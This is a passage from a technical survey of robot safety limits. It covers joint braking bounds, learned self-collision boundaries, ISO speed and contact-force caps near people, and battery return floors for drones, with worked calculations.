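| Constant, generous | 0.28 rad/s | 4.2 N m | 19.3 Hz |
| Constant, cautious | 1.52 rad/s | 3.9 N m | 18.3 Hz |
| From voltage | 0.02 rad/s | 1.5 N m | 4.7 Hz |

Choosing a more cautious constant, the usual fix for this kind of problem, barely reduced the oscillation here and made the speed deviation five times as large.

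The last tests used a four-legged robot with wheels on its legs, whose learned controller had no information about the joint limits. In a two-legged jump, both methods worked with a look-ahead of 0.01 s, though with some oscillation. At 0.05 s, the older method became unstable and failed, while the new one completed the jump within the limits. When the robot stood on two legs and moved its upper limbs, the older method shook the joints so much that the task failed even with its better setting. A joint limit that requires impossible braking can therefore cause an accident.

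Zhang and colleagues state that their method is not a safety guarantee. It ensures only that a motor can produce the acceleration it is commanded to, to the extent that the motor model is correct. It treats each joint separately, leaves out overheating and strong external loads, and needs calibrated motor parameters. For an ordinary factory arm, a designer can get most of the benefit by measuring how hard the arm brakes at top speed, with the heaviest load and in the worst posture, and using that value everywhere. The arm will be slower than it could be, but the square-root bound will hold.

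### Self-collision

Whether a forearm hits the arm's own base depends on all the joint angles together, so separate ranges for each joint can't define the boundary. It also depends on speed, because links that are still apart may be unable to stop before they meet. With an angle and a velocity for each joint, a seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, far more than a reachability grid can handle.

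In *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) learned the boundary between safe and unsafe states from simulated braking. They generated 3 million combinations of joint angles and speeds for a seven-joint Franka arm. From each one, the simulator braked every joint as hard as possible until the arm stopped. They labelled the starting state safe if no links touched along the way and unsafe otherwise, then trained a neural network to score states. When the score gets close to the boundary, the controller accepts only torques that don't lower the score further.

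The labels are cautious in that they mark a state as unsafe if braking can't prevent a self-collision, even if the arm could avoid the collision by swerving. Their accuracy depends on the simulated braking matching the real arm's, and the team acknowledges that the controller needs an accurate model.

On test data, the network classified 99.27% of states correctly and recognised 99.74% of the safe ones. The second figure measures only how rarely the network rejects safe states. The dangerous error is classifying an unsafe state as safe, and together the two figures imply that this happens for at least 0.73% of unsafe states, or 1.2% if half the test states were unsafe. These errors may be more frequent when the network is used as a shield than in a random test, because a controller that pushes against the boundary between safe and unsafe states keeps the robot where the network is least certain.

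On the real arm without the learned constraint, the built-in protection detected an impending self-collision and halted the arm. With the constraint, the arm reached its target, and people could not push it across the boundary by hand. The team had to retrain the network after fitting a different gripper, so changing the tool on an arm like this also changes the envelope.

The formula that selects the torques never relaxes the constraints on joint limits, torque limits and self-collision, but it can violate the constraint on outside obstacles in exchange for a penalty. An assessor should also look for this choice, because when no torque satisfies every constraint, it puts protecting the arm ahead of protecting whatever is next to it, which is the wrong order near people.

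A designer can also catch some of the network's mistakes by repeating the labelling step at run time, which means simulating one braking path from the state the proposed command would lead to. The same controller already makes a similar check for outside obstacles by measuring the smallest clearance along the braking path, and it runs at about 150 cycles a second in simulation.

### Learning the boundary itself

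*VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) finds points on the boundary of the viable states, those from which the arm can still stop within its limits, instead of labelling millions of states far from that boundary. It picks a random posture and a random direction of movement, then uses an optimiser to find the highest viable speed, which gives one boundary point. A network trained on many such points predicts the maximum speed for a given posture and direction, much as the square-root bound does for one joint. This works because a viable arm stays viable when it slows down, provided its motors are strong enough to hold it up in every posture.

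The guarantee covers only the training points. Each lies on the model's true boundary if the optimiser used a long enough time horizon and found a solution that no small change improves. Between these points, the network estimates the boundary. For joints with a top speed of 10 rad/s, the typical error was 0.02 rad/s with one joint, 0.08 with two and 0.18 with three. With three joints, the error on the training points was only 0.09 rad/s, so the network was noticeably less accurate for postures outside the training set.

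The original tests covered only limits on joint angle, speed and torque. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, added obstacles and self-collision. Generating the data took about 10 hours for four moving joints and 72 hours for five. To allow for the network's errors, they lower the maximum speed it outputs by a fixed percentage. This helps in practice but doesn't restore the guarantee, because the smaller set of allowed states may leave out some that the arm has to pass through to stay safe.

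They measured the problem by sampling 100,000 states near the boundary. The solver found no way to stay inside the learned set for 0.91% of the states with four joints and 0.72% with five. Allowing the arm to leave the set and return within 45 control steps lowered these figures only to 0.62% and 0.52%. They fell to 0.02% and 0.07% under the loosest condition the team tested. In theory, meeting that condition is still enough for one of the team's planners always to find a next plan. These figures are estimates too, because a failed search doesn't prove that no way exists.

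Lunardi and colleagues then built planners that require at least one state on the planned path to be in the learned set, and that bring the arm to a stop when they can't find a new plan. In 400 simulated reaching tasks, the best of these failed less than 2% of the time once the speed reduction exceeded 30%. They also ran this planner on a real six-joint arm following a box held by a person, and the arm stayed within every limit. Because of joint friction, however, the planner used its own predictions instead of the measured position, so the trial gives little evidence of how it would handle tracking errors.

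The simulations included a much simpler rule, which requires every plan to end with the arm at rest. It needs no learned set, and it never failed in the reaching tasks. On a combined measure of distance from the target and effort, it did more than 30% worse than the best possible, compared with about 18% worse for the learned sets with a large speed reduction. If that loss of efficiency is acceptable, the simpler rule is the better envelope.

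## Zones and contact limits around people

A robot arm can stay within its joint limits and still hit a person working beside it. Designers have two main ways to prevent injury. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before the two can touch. Under *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch a person while moving, but only at a speed that keeps force and pressure below set limits.

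The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 already listed both methods, but without the details needed to apply them. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, supplied those details, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated most of them when it shifted its focus from the robot to the application. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the two methods now differ in status. The distance formula is in a normative annex, so integrators have to use it, while the force and pressure limits are in an informative annex, which is formally only guidance. However, the main text refers to these limits and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures, so they can hardly ignore the limits.

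### The protective separation distance

The *protective separation distance* is the smallest gap that the standard permits between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. If the gap gets any smaller, the robot has to stop. The distance is a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), Svarny, Tesar and colleagues calculated each term for a KUKA arm that moves at up to 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then takes 0.43 s to stop. They assumed a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the standard's default.

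| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 0.85 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.22 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.0001 m |
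| S | Protective separation distance | 1.17 m |

The person's movement makes up almost three quarters of the total. Faster braking reduces that total by shortening the robot's path and giving the person less time to walk.

An assessor should question some of these values. For S_s, the team used the robot's average speed while braking, which is accurate if the robot brakes at a constant rate. They acknowledge that the specification is stricter. At full speed, S_s would be 0.43 m and the total 1.38 m. They set C to zero because nobody could enter their workspace undetected. C cannot be zero in a cell with a scanner near the floor, since a person leaning forward can have a hand well ahead of their legs.

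The team set Z_d to zero and instead enlarged the required distance for each pair of points, to 1.28 m between the nose and the gripper and 1.33 m between a wrist and the gripper. The added distance accounts for the size of the body and the robot, since the camera locates points on the body, such as the nose and wrists, and the rest of the body extends beyond them. If the camera also misjudges depth by 5 cm, that error needs its own allowance.

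### Speed caps for an approaching person

Like the stopping formula, this one also works in reverse, giving the highest speed that a measured distance permits. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual form of this rule. If d is the current distance, w the person's walking speed, T the reaction time and a the braking rate, then

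v_max = √(w² + (a·T)² + 2a·(d − C)) − a·T − w

C is now a single clearance that also covers measurement errors. Without it, the rule is the one that kept the warehouse robot from meeting a pedestrian while still moving. Parma and colleagues use w = 1.6 m/s, T = 0.15 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and C = 0.25 m, which gives these caps:

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s |
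| 1 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.13 m/s |
| 0.49 m | 0 |

The robot has to be stationary when a person is 0.49 m away, because the person could walk 0.24 m before it starts to brake and the clearance adds 0.25 m. The rule assumes that everybody is always about to walk straight at the robot, so somebody who stands at a bench 0.6 m away all morning keeps the arm moving very slowly the whole time. If people have to work that close, the designer has to consider permitting contact.

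### How fast a robot may touch somebody

The speed cap for contact comes from a simple collision model, which *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives step by step. In the model, the robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v towards a stationary mass m_H, which is the body part. The soft tissue is a spring of stiffness k between them.

1. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Their total momentum stays the same, so this speed is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H).
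2. By then, the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H) is called the *reduced mass*.
3. The spring has stored this energy. A spring pushing back with force F stores F²/(2k).
4. Setting the two energies equal gives F = v·√(μ·k).

The force therefore stays within a limit F_max as long as

v ≤ F_max / √(μ·k)

The specification reaches the same result by assuming that the robot does not rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound starts.

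Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for each body region. For m_R, the specification uses half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the full mass of its tool and load. Zanella and colleagues calculate 5.5 kg for a bare Franka Emika Panda arm. With that arm, the caps for a hand and a chest are:

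| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit | 140 N | 140 N |
| Stiffness k | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass μ | 0.54 kg | 4.87 kg |
| Speed cap | 0.69 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Speed cap with the force limit doubled for brief contact | 1.39 m/s | 0.80 m/s |

The hand and chest have the same force limit, and the hand is three times as stiff, but the robot may hit the hand at a higher speed. The hand is so light that the robot knocks it out of the way before the force builds up. For the same reason, the robot's mass has little effect on the hand's speed limit. A 3 kg load lowers the speed limit for brief contact from 1.39 to 1.37 m/s for the hand, and from 0.80 to 0.67 m/s for the chest.

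The masses in the specification differ from the weights of the body parts alone. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. It uses 75 kg for a thigh, the weight of the whole person, because somebody standing on that leg can't pull it back.

### Where the limits come from

The force and pressure limits are based on pain, which usually starts well before injury, so they leave some room for error. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a measuring device against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The specification also draws on earlier recommendations from German accident insurers.

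These studies covered only slow, sustained pressure, whereas a collision starts with a short blow. For contacts of less than 0.5 s, the specification at least doubles the limits because tissue tolerates brief loads better. Zanella and colleagues note that the limits for the face, skull and forehead stay the same.

These numbers come from a sample of 100 healthy adults, so a designer shouldn't apply them to a robot in a shop or a care home, where it may touch children or frail people. The specification states that its data are limited and may need revision. Zanella and colleagues point to newer experiments that measured pain in impacts, which would be a better basis than doubling a figure for slow pressure.

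Some researchers limit collision energy instead, often using thresholds from car-crash research. Those thresholds mostly describe serious injuries such as skull fractures. Energy alone also doesn't predict pain, since a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results.

### When the hand cannot move away

In the collision model, the hand is free to move when the robot hits it, but a hand lying flat on a table is trapped. Zanella and colleagues treat a trapped body part as if it had infinite mass, so the reduced mass becomes the full mass of the robot and the speed cap becomes F_max/√(k·m_R). For the Panda arm and the limit for sustained contact, this gives 0.38 m/s for the chest, close to the 0.40 m/s above, and 0.22 m/s for the hand, instead of 0.69 m/s.

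Their most important criticism is that the specification uses a lower force limit for sustained contact than for brief contact but leaves the masses in the formula unchanged. A designer who follows the specification could let a robot hit a trapped hand at three times the speed that the pain limit allows.

It is also unclear which limit applies if the robot traps a hand only briefly. Many robot arms detect a collision and back away within a fraction of a second. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines sustained and brief contact inconsistently. One passage distinguishes them by whether the body part can move away, and another also by how long the force lasts. A hand trapped for a tenth of a second fits neither definition properly. Kirschner and colleagues quote guidance from TÜV Austria, a testing company, that could be read as treating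 this case as brief contact.

For the Panda arm, the choice of interpretation changes the cap by a factor of six:

| Interpretation | Speed cap for the hand |
|---|---|
| Brief contact, hand free to move | 1.39 m/s |
| Brief contact, hand trapped | 0.43 m/s |
| Sustained contact, hand trapped | 0.22 m/s |

Kirschner and colleagues tested several interpretations of the specification on four commercial arms and concluded that designers may apply it incorrectly. They recommend assessing separately whether the body part is trapped and how long the force lasts. The 2025 standard may not have resolved this problem. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it keeps the old distinction and classifies a contact as brief if the person can recoil or retract afterwards, which a hand can do once the robot has backed away.

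Until the standard is clearer, the safest choice is the lowest cap wherever the robot could press a hand against a surface. The designer could also remove the surface, or keep the robot's path far enough from it to leave room for a hand.

### Robot mass, contact area and unknown body parts

The robot's mass in the formula is only an approximation. The mass a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, because some joints give way more easily than others. Zanella and colleagues calculated this mass for the Panda arm in postures throughout its workspace and in 20 directions. Compared with using these calculated masses, using the specification's constant mass reduced the average speed cap for brief contact by 43% for the chest and 10% for the hand.

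Using the constant mass gives up some speed and still isn't safe in every posture. In some postures the real mass is higher than the constant one, so the specification permits too high a speed. The averages aren't safe limits either, since many postures need a lower cap. A designer who wants the extra speed has to compute the mass for the current posture, which takes an accurate model of the arm and its load.

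Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi suggest using a software controller to make the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which raises the permitted speed. They simulate it on a simple three-joint arm and a Panda. A real impact can reach its peak force within a few hundredths of a second, and until the controller reacts, the arm hits the person with its actual mass. An assessor should ask for measured impact forces before accepting a higher speed limit based on this controller.

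Contact area also matters, because the same force hurts more on a small spot. Svarny and colleagues calculated their cap from the pressure limit for brief contact with the chest, 240 N/cm², and assumed a contact area of 1 cm². With a robot mass of 12 kg, this gave 0.50 m/s. Zanella and colleagues argue that doubling the area would double the permitted speed, but that holds only while pressure is the stricter limit. Once the area exceeds 1.2 cm², the doubled force limit of 280 N becomes stricter and caps this robot's speed at 0.58 m/s. Padding a sharp edge is still worthwhile, but it won't double the permitted speed if both limits apply.

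Robots lose the most speed when the designer doesn't know which part of the body they might hit and has to assume the face, which has the lowest limits. This restricts the Panda arm to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the person's head could be trapped. Zanella and colleagues estimate that a robot could move more than ten times as fast if sensors reliably established that it could touch only an arm or torso and could not trap it. Few factories have such sensors.

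The formula also covers only collisions. When a person and a robot carry a panel together, they stay in contact for minutes, and the hazard is repeated strain on muscles and joints. Zanella and colleagues found no adequate limits for this in current standards.

### Both methods in one cell

A robot can rely on separation when people are far away and on contact limits when they are close. The robot in Svarny and colleagues' cell moves at up to 1 m/s while nobody is near. When any tracked part of a person comes within 1.33 m, plus the allowances for body size, the robot slows to 0.42 m/s, just below its speed cap for contact with the chest. It stops only if the person's head comes within 0.60 m, because the team read the specification as forbidding any contact with the head while the robot is moving.

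They compared this with four other arrangements in a pick-and-place task where a person regularly reached in to swap an object. Stopping only for the head gave the shortest task time. The arrangements that measured distances from the robot's base were slower, partly because they had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 m to every distance, even when the arm was folded.

For this task, a trapped hand is probably a worse case than the chest impact that the team called the worst. The person reaches onto a table, where the robot could trap a hand. With this heavier arm, the speed cap for a trapped hand is about 0.15 m/s, and the robot moves almost three times that fast. The cell would need a lower speed near the table or a rule that also stops the robot for hands.

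### How large a protective field should be

Most factory cells use a laser scanner with a fixed protective field, as driverless trucks do, instead of tracking hands and heads. The size of this field affects output considerably. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), from the Fraunhofer research institute for manufacturing in Stuttgart, describe a way to choose the size in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*.

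A large field lets the robot move fast because it has more room to stop, but the field may extend into an aisle, where anyone walking past stops the robot. A small field avoids these stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. Harder braking isn't always possible, since it strains the drives and can shake a heavy workpiece loose.

An illustrative calculation shows how the best size can lie in between. The speeds come from the formula and values that Parma and colleagues use. It assumes a loss of 10 s for each stop and 90 s an hour for each 10% reduction in speed.

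| Field | Speed cap | Stops per hour | Lost to stops | Lost to lower speed | Total lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s | 90 | 900 s | 0 s | 900 s |
| 1.4 m | 0.93 m/s | 15 | 150 s | 305 s | 455 s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | 3 | 30 s | 540 s | 570 s |

If the aisle were quieter and the largest field caused only 20 stops an hour, that field would lose 200 s of each hour and be the best of the three. The right size therefore depends on the traffic around the cell, which is still unknown at installation.

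Bajrami and colleagues measure this traffic with a depth camera over several shifts. Their software tracks where people stand and walk, and distinguishes those working at the cell from those passing by. It then replays the recorded movements against each candidate field and counts the stops that field would have caused. Every candidate must satisfy the separation formula, so a person who does something the camera never recorded still has the full protective distance.

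The camera only produces a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviews and puts through the usual approval. If the camera miscounts people, the firm may get a less productive field, but the scanner still stops the robot. The participating companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell otherwise.

The team tested the method in two production cells at two companies. In one, they could reduce the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. With Parma and colleagues' values, the same reduction would lower the permitted speed from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s, or require 40% harder braking to keep the original speed. The cells still gained output, which suggests that unnecessary stops had been reducing it more than a lower speed would. The team acknowledges that two cells are too few to generalise from, and confidentiality agreements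 prevented them from publishing the full data.

They could not find any other companies to test the system. Companies worried about data protection, and the two participants were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of German system integrators that found a similar reluctance. Two thirds expected safety data to help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running. This is reasonable for a firm whose cell works and has the required documentation. The team concludes that the best time to use such data is before the cell is approved.

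Other researchers change the zone while the robot moves. Scalera and colleagues' controller continuously adjusts the zones to the arm's motion and braking ability. Bajrami and colleagues report that it cut total task time by up to 26.5% compared with a similar dynamic method and by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones. These are best cases from tests with idealised sensing, so a designer shouldn't expect the same savings on a factory floor. Such a controller must also track people's positions continuously, and a sensor error could lead to an injury.

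### Slowing down or moving aside

A robot near a person can slow down on its planned path or move out of the way. Parma and colleagues compared three controllers on a simulated Universal Robots arm doing a continuous pick-and-place task. All three used the same recording of a person's movements.

The baseline follows its path exactly and slows down according to the speed formula above. The other two use a barrier function based on a prediction of how close the person would come if the robot braked now. They calculate this at every control step, using the person's measured speed and acceleration instead of a constant 1.6 m/s. One may leave the path freely to avoid the person, while the other may stray only a limited distance but can also slow down along the path.

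| Controller | Laps in 15,000 s | Waypoints reached | Mean path error, simulated | Mean path error, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline on a fixed path | 41 | 100% | None by design | None by design |
| Prediction, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% | 3.8 cm | 2.3 cm |
| Prediction, limited deviation | 789 | 92.9% | 1.4 cm | 1.1 cm |

The baseline took about six minutes per lap, while the others took 15 to 19 seconds. The controller that could leave its path freely completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints. If each waypoint is a part to pick up or put down, it did the equivalent of 625 complete laps, compared with 733 for the controller with limited deviation. Leaving the path freely also took the arm into the person's workspace.

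The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from predicting the person's motion and how much from leaving the path, because both changed at once. Testing a fixed-path controller with the same prediction would have separated the two effects.

The prediction also weakens the protection. Suppose a person stands still 1 m from the robot. Because the person's measured speed is zero, the stopping calculation lets the robot move at almost 1.6 m/s, whereas the standard formula permits 0.56 m/s. If the person suddenly walked towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot would still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when they met, even if it started to brake after 0.15 s. Nobody reaches walking speed instantly, and the real controller could also swerve, but the standard uses a constant 1.6 m/s to protect against this kind of sudden movement.

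A milder problem occurred in the test with a real arm, where the predicted distance sometimes fell below the 0.25 m clearance while the robot was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues explain that the person approached faster than estimated and the arm could not reverse at once. They propose a larger clearance. Their claim that the method mathematically guarantees safety therefore holds only if people accelerate as predicted.

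The solver also missed its deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second. Each time, the robot repeated its previous command. Repeating a command for two milliseconds does little harm, but the designer should limit how many times in a row the robot can do this.

Staying on the path also helps if the controller learned its task from demonstrations. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) add a shield to such controllers, including a vision-language-action model. The shield converts the controller's next few actions into a path, then slows or stops the arm along it. It checks the plan against every position the person could reach within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration, rather than against a single prediction.

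In one test, a real arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person picked up green ones beside it. The robot succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with the shield, and in 43% with a barrier function that pushed the arm away from the person. The team found that the push often took the arm to positions absent from the demonstrations, from which the controller struggled to recover.

The team also tested tasks that require contact, limiting the arm's kinetic energy in each. When the robot took a block from a person's hand, the limit was 0.265 J if the hand was free and 0.014 J if the robot could trap it. For an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.31 and 0.07 m/s. The 0.014 J limit is about a ninth of the 0.13 J that the specification's values give for a hand, partly because such limits also depend on the shape of the contacting part. When the robot fed someone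 with a fork, the limit was 0.001 J, which corresponds to about 0.02 m/s, to protect the eyes. The team used a printed face for the measured feeding runs.

Across all four combinations of task and controller, the robots succeeded in 80% of runs with the shield and 79% without it. The team recorded no violations of the safety limits with the shield, but without it the robots broke them in every run and were in violation 56% of the time.

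## Battery floors and the point of no return

Stopping is a good response to a wall, a joint limit or a person, but it does not help a drone whose battery is running out, because hovering uses energy too. The shield has to intervene while the machine can still reach a state where losing power does no harm. The *battery floor* is the energy level below which the machine must stop its task and go to such a state.

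What the floor has to pay for depends on the harm. A drone has to land before it falls, an arm has to put down its load before it drops it, and a wheeled robot has to get clear of aisles and exits. A legged robot may collapse, but on level ground it can usually sit down within seconds. (On a staircase, it has to get off the stairs first.)

### Fixed floors and floors that depend on distance

The simplest rule is to turn back at a fixed percentage of charge. For example, a drone might fly for 1,200 s on a full battery, move through the air at 10 m/s and need 60 s to land. A 15% floor leaves it 180 s of flight, including landing, so in still air it can return from up to 1.2 km away.

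From 2 km away, the drone needs 200 s to fly back and 60 s to land. Those 260 s use 22% of a full battery, so 22% is the point of no return at this distance. If the drone turns back at 15%, its battery runs out in the air, 200 m short of home.

A floor that depends on distance starts from the time the return takes and adds a margin:

floor = f · (d/(v − w) + t_land) + r

Here d is the distance home, v the airspeed, w the headwind on the way back and t_land the landing time. The factor f covers errors that grow with the length of the trip, and r is a fixed reserve. With f = 1.1 and r = 100 s, the drone has to turn back from 2 km away with 386 s of flight time left, or 32% of its battery. A 5 m/s headwind halves its ground speed and raises the floor to 606 s, or about 51%.

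| Distance from home | Floor in still air | Floor with a 5 m/s headwind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 14% | 14% |
| 1 km | 23% | 32% |
| 2 km | 32% | 51% |
| 4 km | 51% | 87% |

A fixed floor that was safe in all of these cases would have to be 87%, which leaves almost nothing for the task.

Wind is easy to overlook because it often helps on the way out. With a 5 m/s tailwind, the drone leaves home at 15 m/s over the ground but can return at only 5 m/s. By the formula, it has to turn back after four minutes, 3.6 km from home, with 80% of its charge left.

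The wind can also rise after the drone has turned back. Suppose it leaves the 2 km point with 386 s of flight time left, as the still-air rule requires, and immediately meets a 5 m/s headwind. After 266 s it has covered 1.3 km and has 10% charge left. If its autopilot lands it at 10%, it comes down 670 m from home, whether or not the ground there is safe to land on. *Energy-Aware Wind-Resilient Routing for Truck-Assisted Multi-UAV Delivery under Wind Uncertainty* (2026) compares delivery routes under uncertain wind and finds that replanning in response to the wind does not by itself guarantee a return. Most of its baseline methods had minimum energy margins near or below zero, especially with the smaller of two batteries.

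The distance in the formula must be the length of a route the drone can fly. Indoors, a drone may be 5 m from its take-off point through a wall but 40 m away through the doorways. KrisshnaKumar, Yang and Niinuma (2026), in *Return-to-Home Feasible Micro-Aerial Vehicle Exploration for 3D Gaussian Splatting Reconstruction*, describe a drone that maps a building as it explores. It computes the fastest routes on a network of waypoints, and accepts a new destination only if

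time to get there + time home from there + reserve ≤ flight time left

This check is reliable only if the map is accurate. Gaps and noise in the depth images can put waypoints behind a wall, and a route home through them may be impassable. The software therefore discards waypoints that are not near space the camera has found to be empty. It also discards links that pass through occupied cells.

### Battery failsafes in PX4 and ArduPilot

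PX4 has three battery levels, called warn, critical and emergency. Under the recommended setting, the drone returns at the critical level and lands immediately at the emergency level. The development version also offers flight termination at the emergency level, which may suit drones with a parachute because a parachute works without power. By default, PX4 won't arm the motors if the charge is below the critical level.

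The drone maker Skydio uses similar levels, and its *Supported MAVLink Parameters* lists defaults equivalent to 15%, 7% and 5%. On the illustrative drone, 7% would be 84 s of flight, enough to return from 240 m, and 5% would be exactly the 60 s it needs to land. Levels this low leave little time to return, so a drone that flies far also needs a rule that accounts for distance.

PX4's recommended setting includes such a rule. The autopilot estimates how long the return would take along its planned path, including climb, descent and landing, then applies a factor and adds a fixed margin, as in the formula above. It turns the drone back when the remaining flight time drops to that figure, a point pilots call "bingo fuel". PX4 doesn't cancel the return if the estimate later improves.

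Operators can also define alternative landing places, called rally points. In one of its return modes, PX4 compares home with the closest eligible rally point and uses the shorter return time. For the example drone 2 km from home, a landing place 500 m away would lower the battery floor from 32% to 18%.

According to PX4's documentation, the distance-aware return failsafe never triggers without an estimate of the remaining flight time, and the operator gets no warning. This happens by default with a battery that PX4 measures itself, because the battery's capacity is unset until someone enters it. Some batteries that report their own charge don't provide a remaining time either. The failsafe also stays inactive when PX4 has no valid position or home position, or when a mission is loaded and one of two return types is selected. In all these cases, only the fixed battery levels protect the drone.

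PX4 thus treats a missing reading as safe, when a predicate should return "unsafe". An operator can avoid most of this problem by entering the battery's capacity and not taking off until the autopilot shows a plausible remaining time. PX4 can also enforce a maximum flight time without a battery estimate, but this limit is off by default. Most of its failsafes first hold the drone in place for a few seconds so the operator can step in, and the reserve has to cover that delay too.

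The *Battery Failsafe* guide for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, describes fixed floors. The autopilot acts when the voltage stays below a threshold for more than 10 s or the remaining capacity falls below its own threshold, for which the guide suggests 20%. Operators can add a lower pair of thresholds, so that the drone returns at the higher pair and lands at the lower.

The default voltage threshold is 10.5 V, which is 3.5 V per cell for a three-cell battery but only 2.6 V per cell for a four-cell one. A lithium-polymer cell is practically empty at about 3 V, so an operator who fits a four-cell battery and keeps the default has no useful voltage floor.

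### How much charge is really left

Autopilots have to estimate the remaining charge, and the obvious clue, voltage, is misleading. It falls as the battery empties, but it also sags whenever the motors draw more current:

measured voltage = resting voltage − current × internal resistance

Suppose a three-cell battery has a resting voltage of 11.1 V and an internal resistance of 0.02 Ω. While the drone hovers at 15 A, the autopilot measures 10.8 V. In a fast climb at 40 A, it measures 10.3 V, which is below ArduPilot's default threshold even though the charge has barely changed. The 10 s delay filters out short bursts of power but not a long climb.

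ArduPilot can correct for sag by adding the lost voltage back. According to a post in the ArduPilot forum thread *BATT_FS_VOLTSRC Parameter Value*, this gives worn batteries a smaller margin, although they need a larger one because their internal resistance is higher. If the resistance in the example has doubled to 0.04 Ω, the motors receive only 8.9 V at a corrected reading of 10.5 V and a current of 40 A, compared with 9.7 V when the battery was new.

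According to another thread, *Can someone help me understand the BATT_FS_VOLTSRC parameter?*, the resistance the autopilot calculates tracks a battery's charge cycles and past stress well. Operators could therefore use it to decide when to retire a battery.

Instead of relying on voltage, an autopilot can count the charge that leaves the battery. This works only if the count starts from the battery's actual charge. If someone fits a 5,000 mAh battery that is only 80% charged and the autopilot assumes it is full, the display shows 20% when the battery is empty. The same happens if a fully charged battery has aged to 4,000 mAh but the capacity is still set to 5,000. PX4's *Battery Estimation Tuning (Power Setup)* describes a method that combines the count with the sag-corrected voltage, so each can partly correct the other. PX4's default is the raw voltage, which gives only coarse estimates.

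Cold raises a battery's internal resistance and reduces the charge it can deliver, so a capacity measured in a warm workshop is too high for a winter flight. Suppose the true capacity is 20% below the setting. When PX4 estimates 386 s of flight, the illustrative drone has about 309 s, which still covers the 260 s it needs from 2 km in still air. In the headwind, when PX4 estimates 606 s, the drone has about 485 s and needs 460 s, so the capacity error cuts the margin from 146 s to about 25 s.

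A weak battery also limits how hard the motors can push, which matters most in gusts. *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* (2026) presents a planner that accounts for this limit. On a 150-second mission, the planner lowered the flight path by 2.4 to 3.7 m to avoid the centre of a disturbance, which cut energy use from 14.11 to 13.06 Wh. However, the battery started at 92% and neither flight reached the motor limit, so the test shows the benefit of avoiding gusts but not how the planner performs with a weak battery.

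### Energy as a barrier function

A failsafe switches to a different flight mode when the battery reaches a threshold, while a control barrier function can adjust the robot's movements gradually as its energy runs down.

Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, use this to keep robots working for much longer than one charge lasts. For a battery level E, their function is

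h = (E_max − E) · (E − E_min)

This is positive as long as the battery is between its floor and full charge.

They assume the battery drains at its fastest rate whatever the robot is doing. This is cautious, but it means a command affects the battery only through where it takes the robot. The shield therefore has to apply the rate condition twice, as it does for a drone that takes acceleration commands.

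The designer describes the chargers as peaks in a field spread over the floor. The constraint directs the robot using the slope of that field, rather than a distance in the formula for h. If the field is flat far from a charger, the constraint gives the robot no direction there. The designer has to shape the field and tune the rate limits so that the robot leaves early enough.

A second, softer constraint keeps a robot at the charger until its battery is full. Without it, the robot may leave as soon as its charge is above the battery floor and have to return shortly afterward. In simulation, the robot deviated less from its task over the whole run when this constraint was on.

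Notomista and Egerstedt tested the method with seven small wheeled robots that spread out to monitor a 4.5 × 3.5 m area with wireless chargers along one edge. The robots drove to the chargers when they needed to, and all seven batteries stayed within their limits. The floor was open and the charger positions were known, so the test is little evidence of how the method would work in buildings with walls and dead ends.

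Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, put the route home into the function itself. Leaving out the small radius around the charger, it is

h = E − P(v) · L/v

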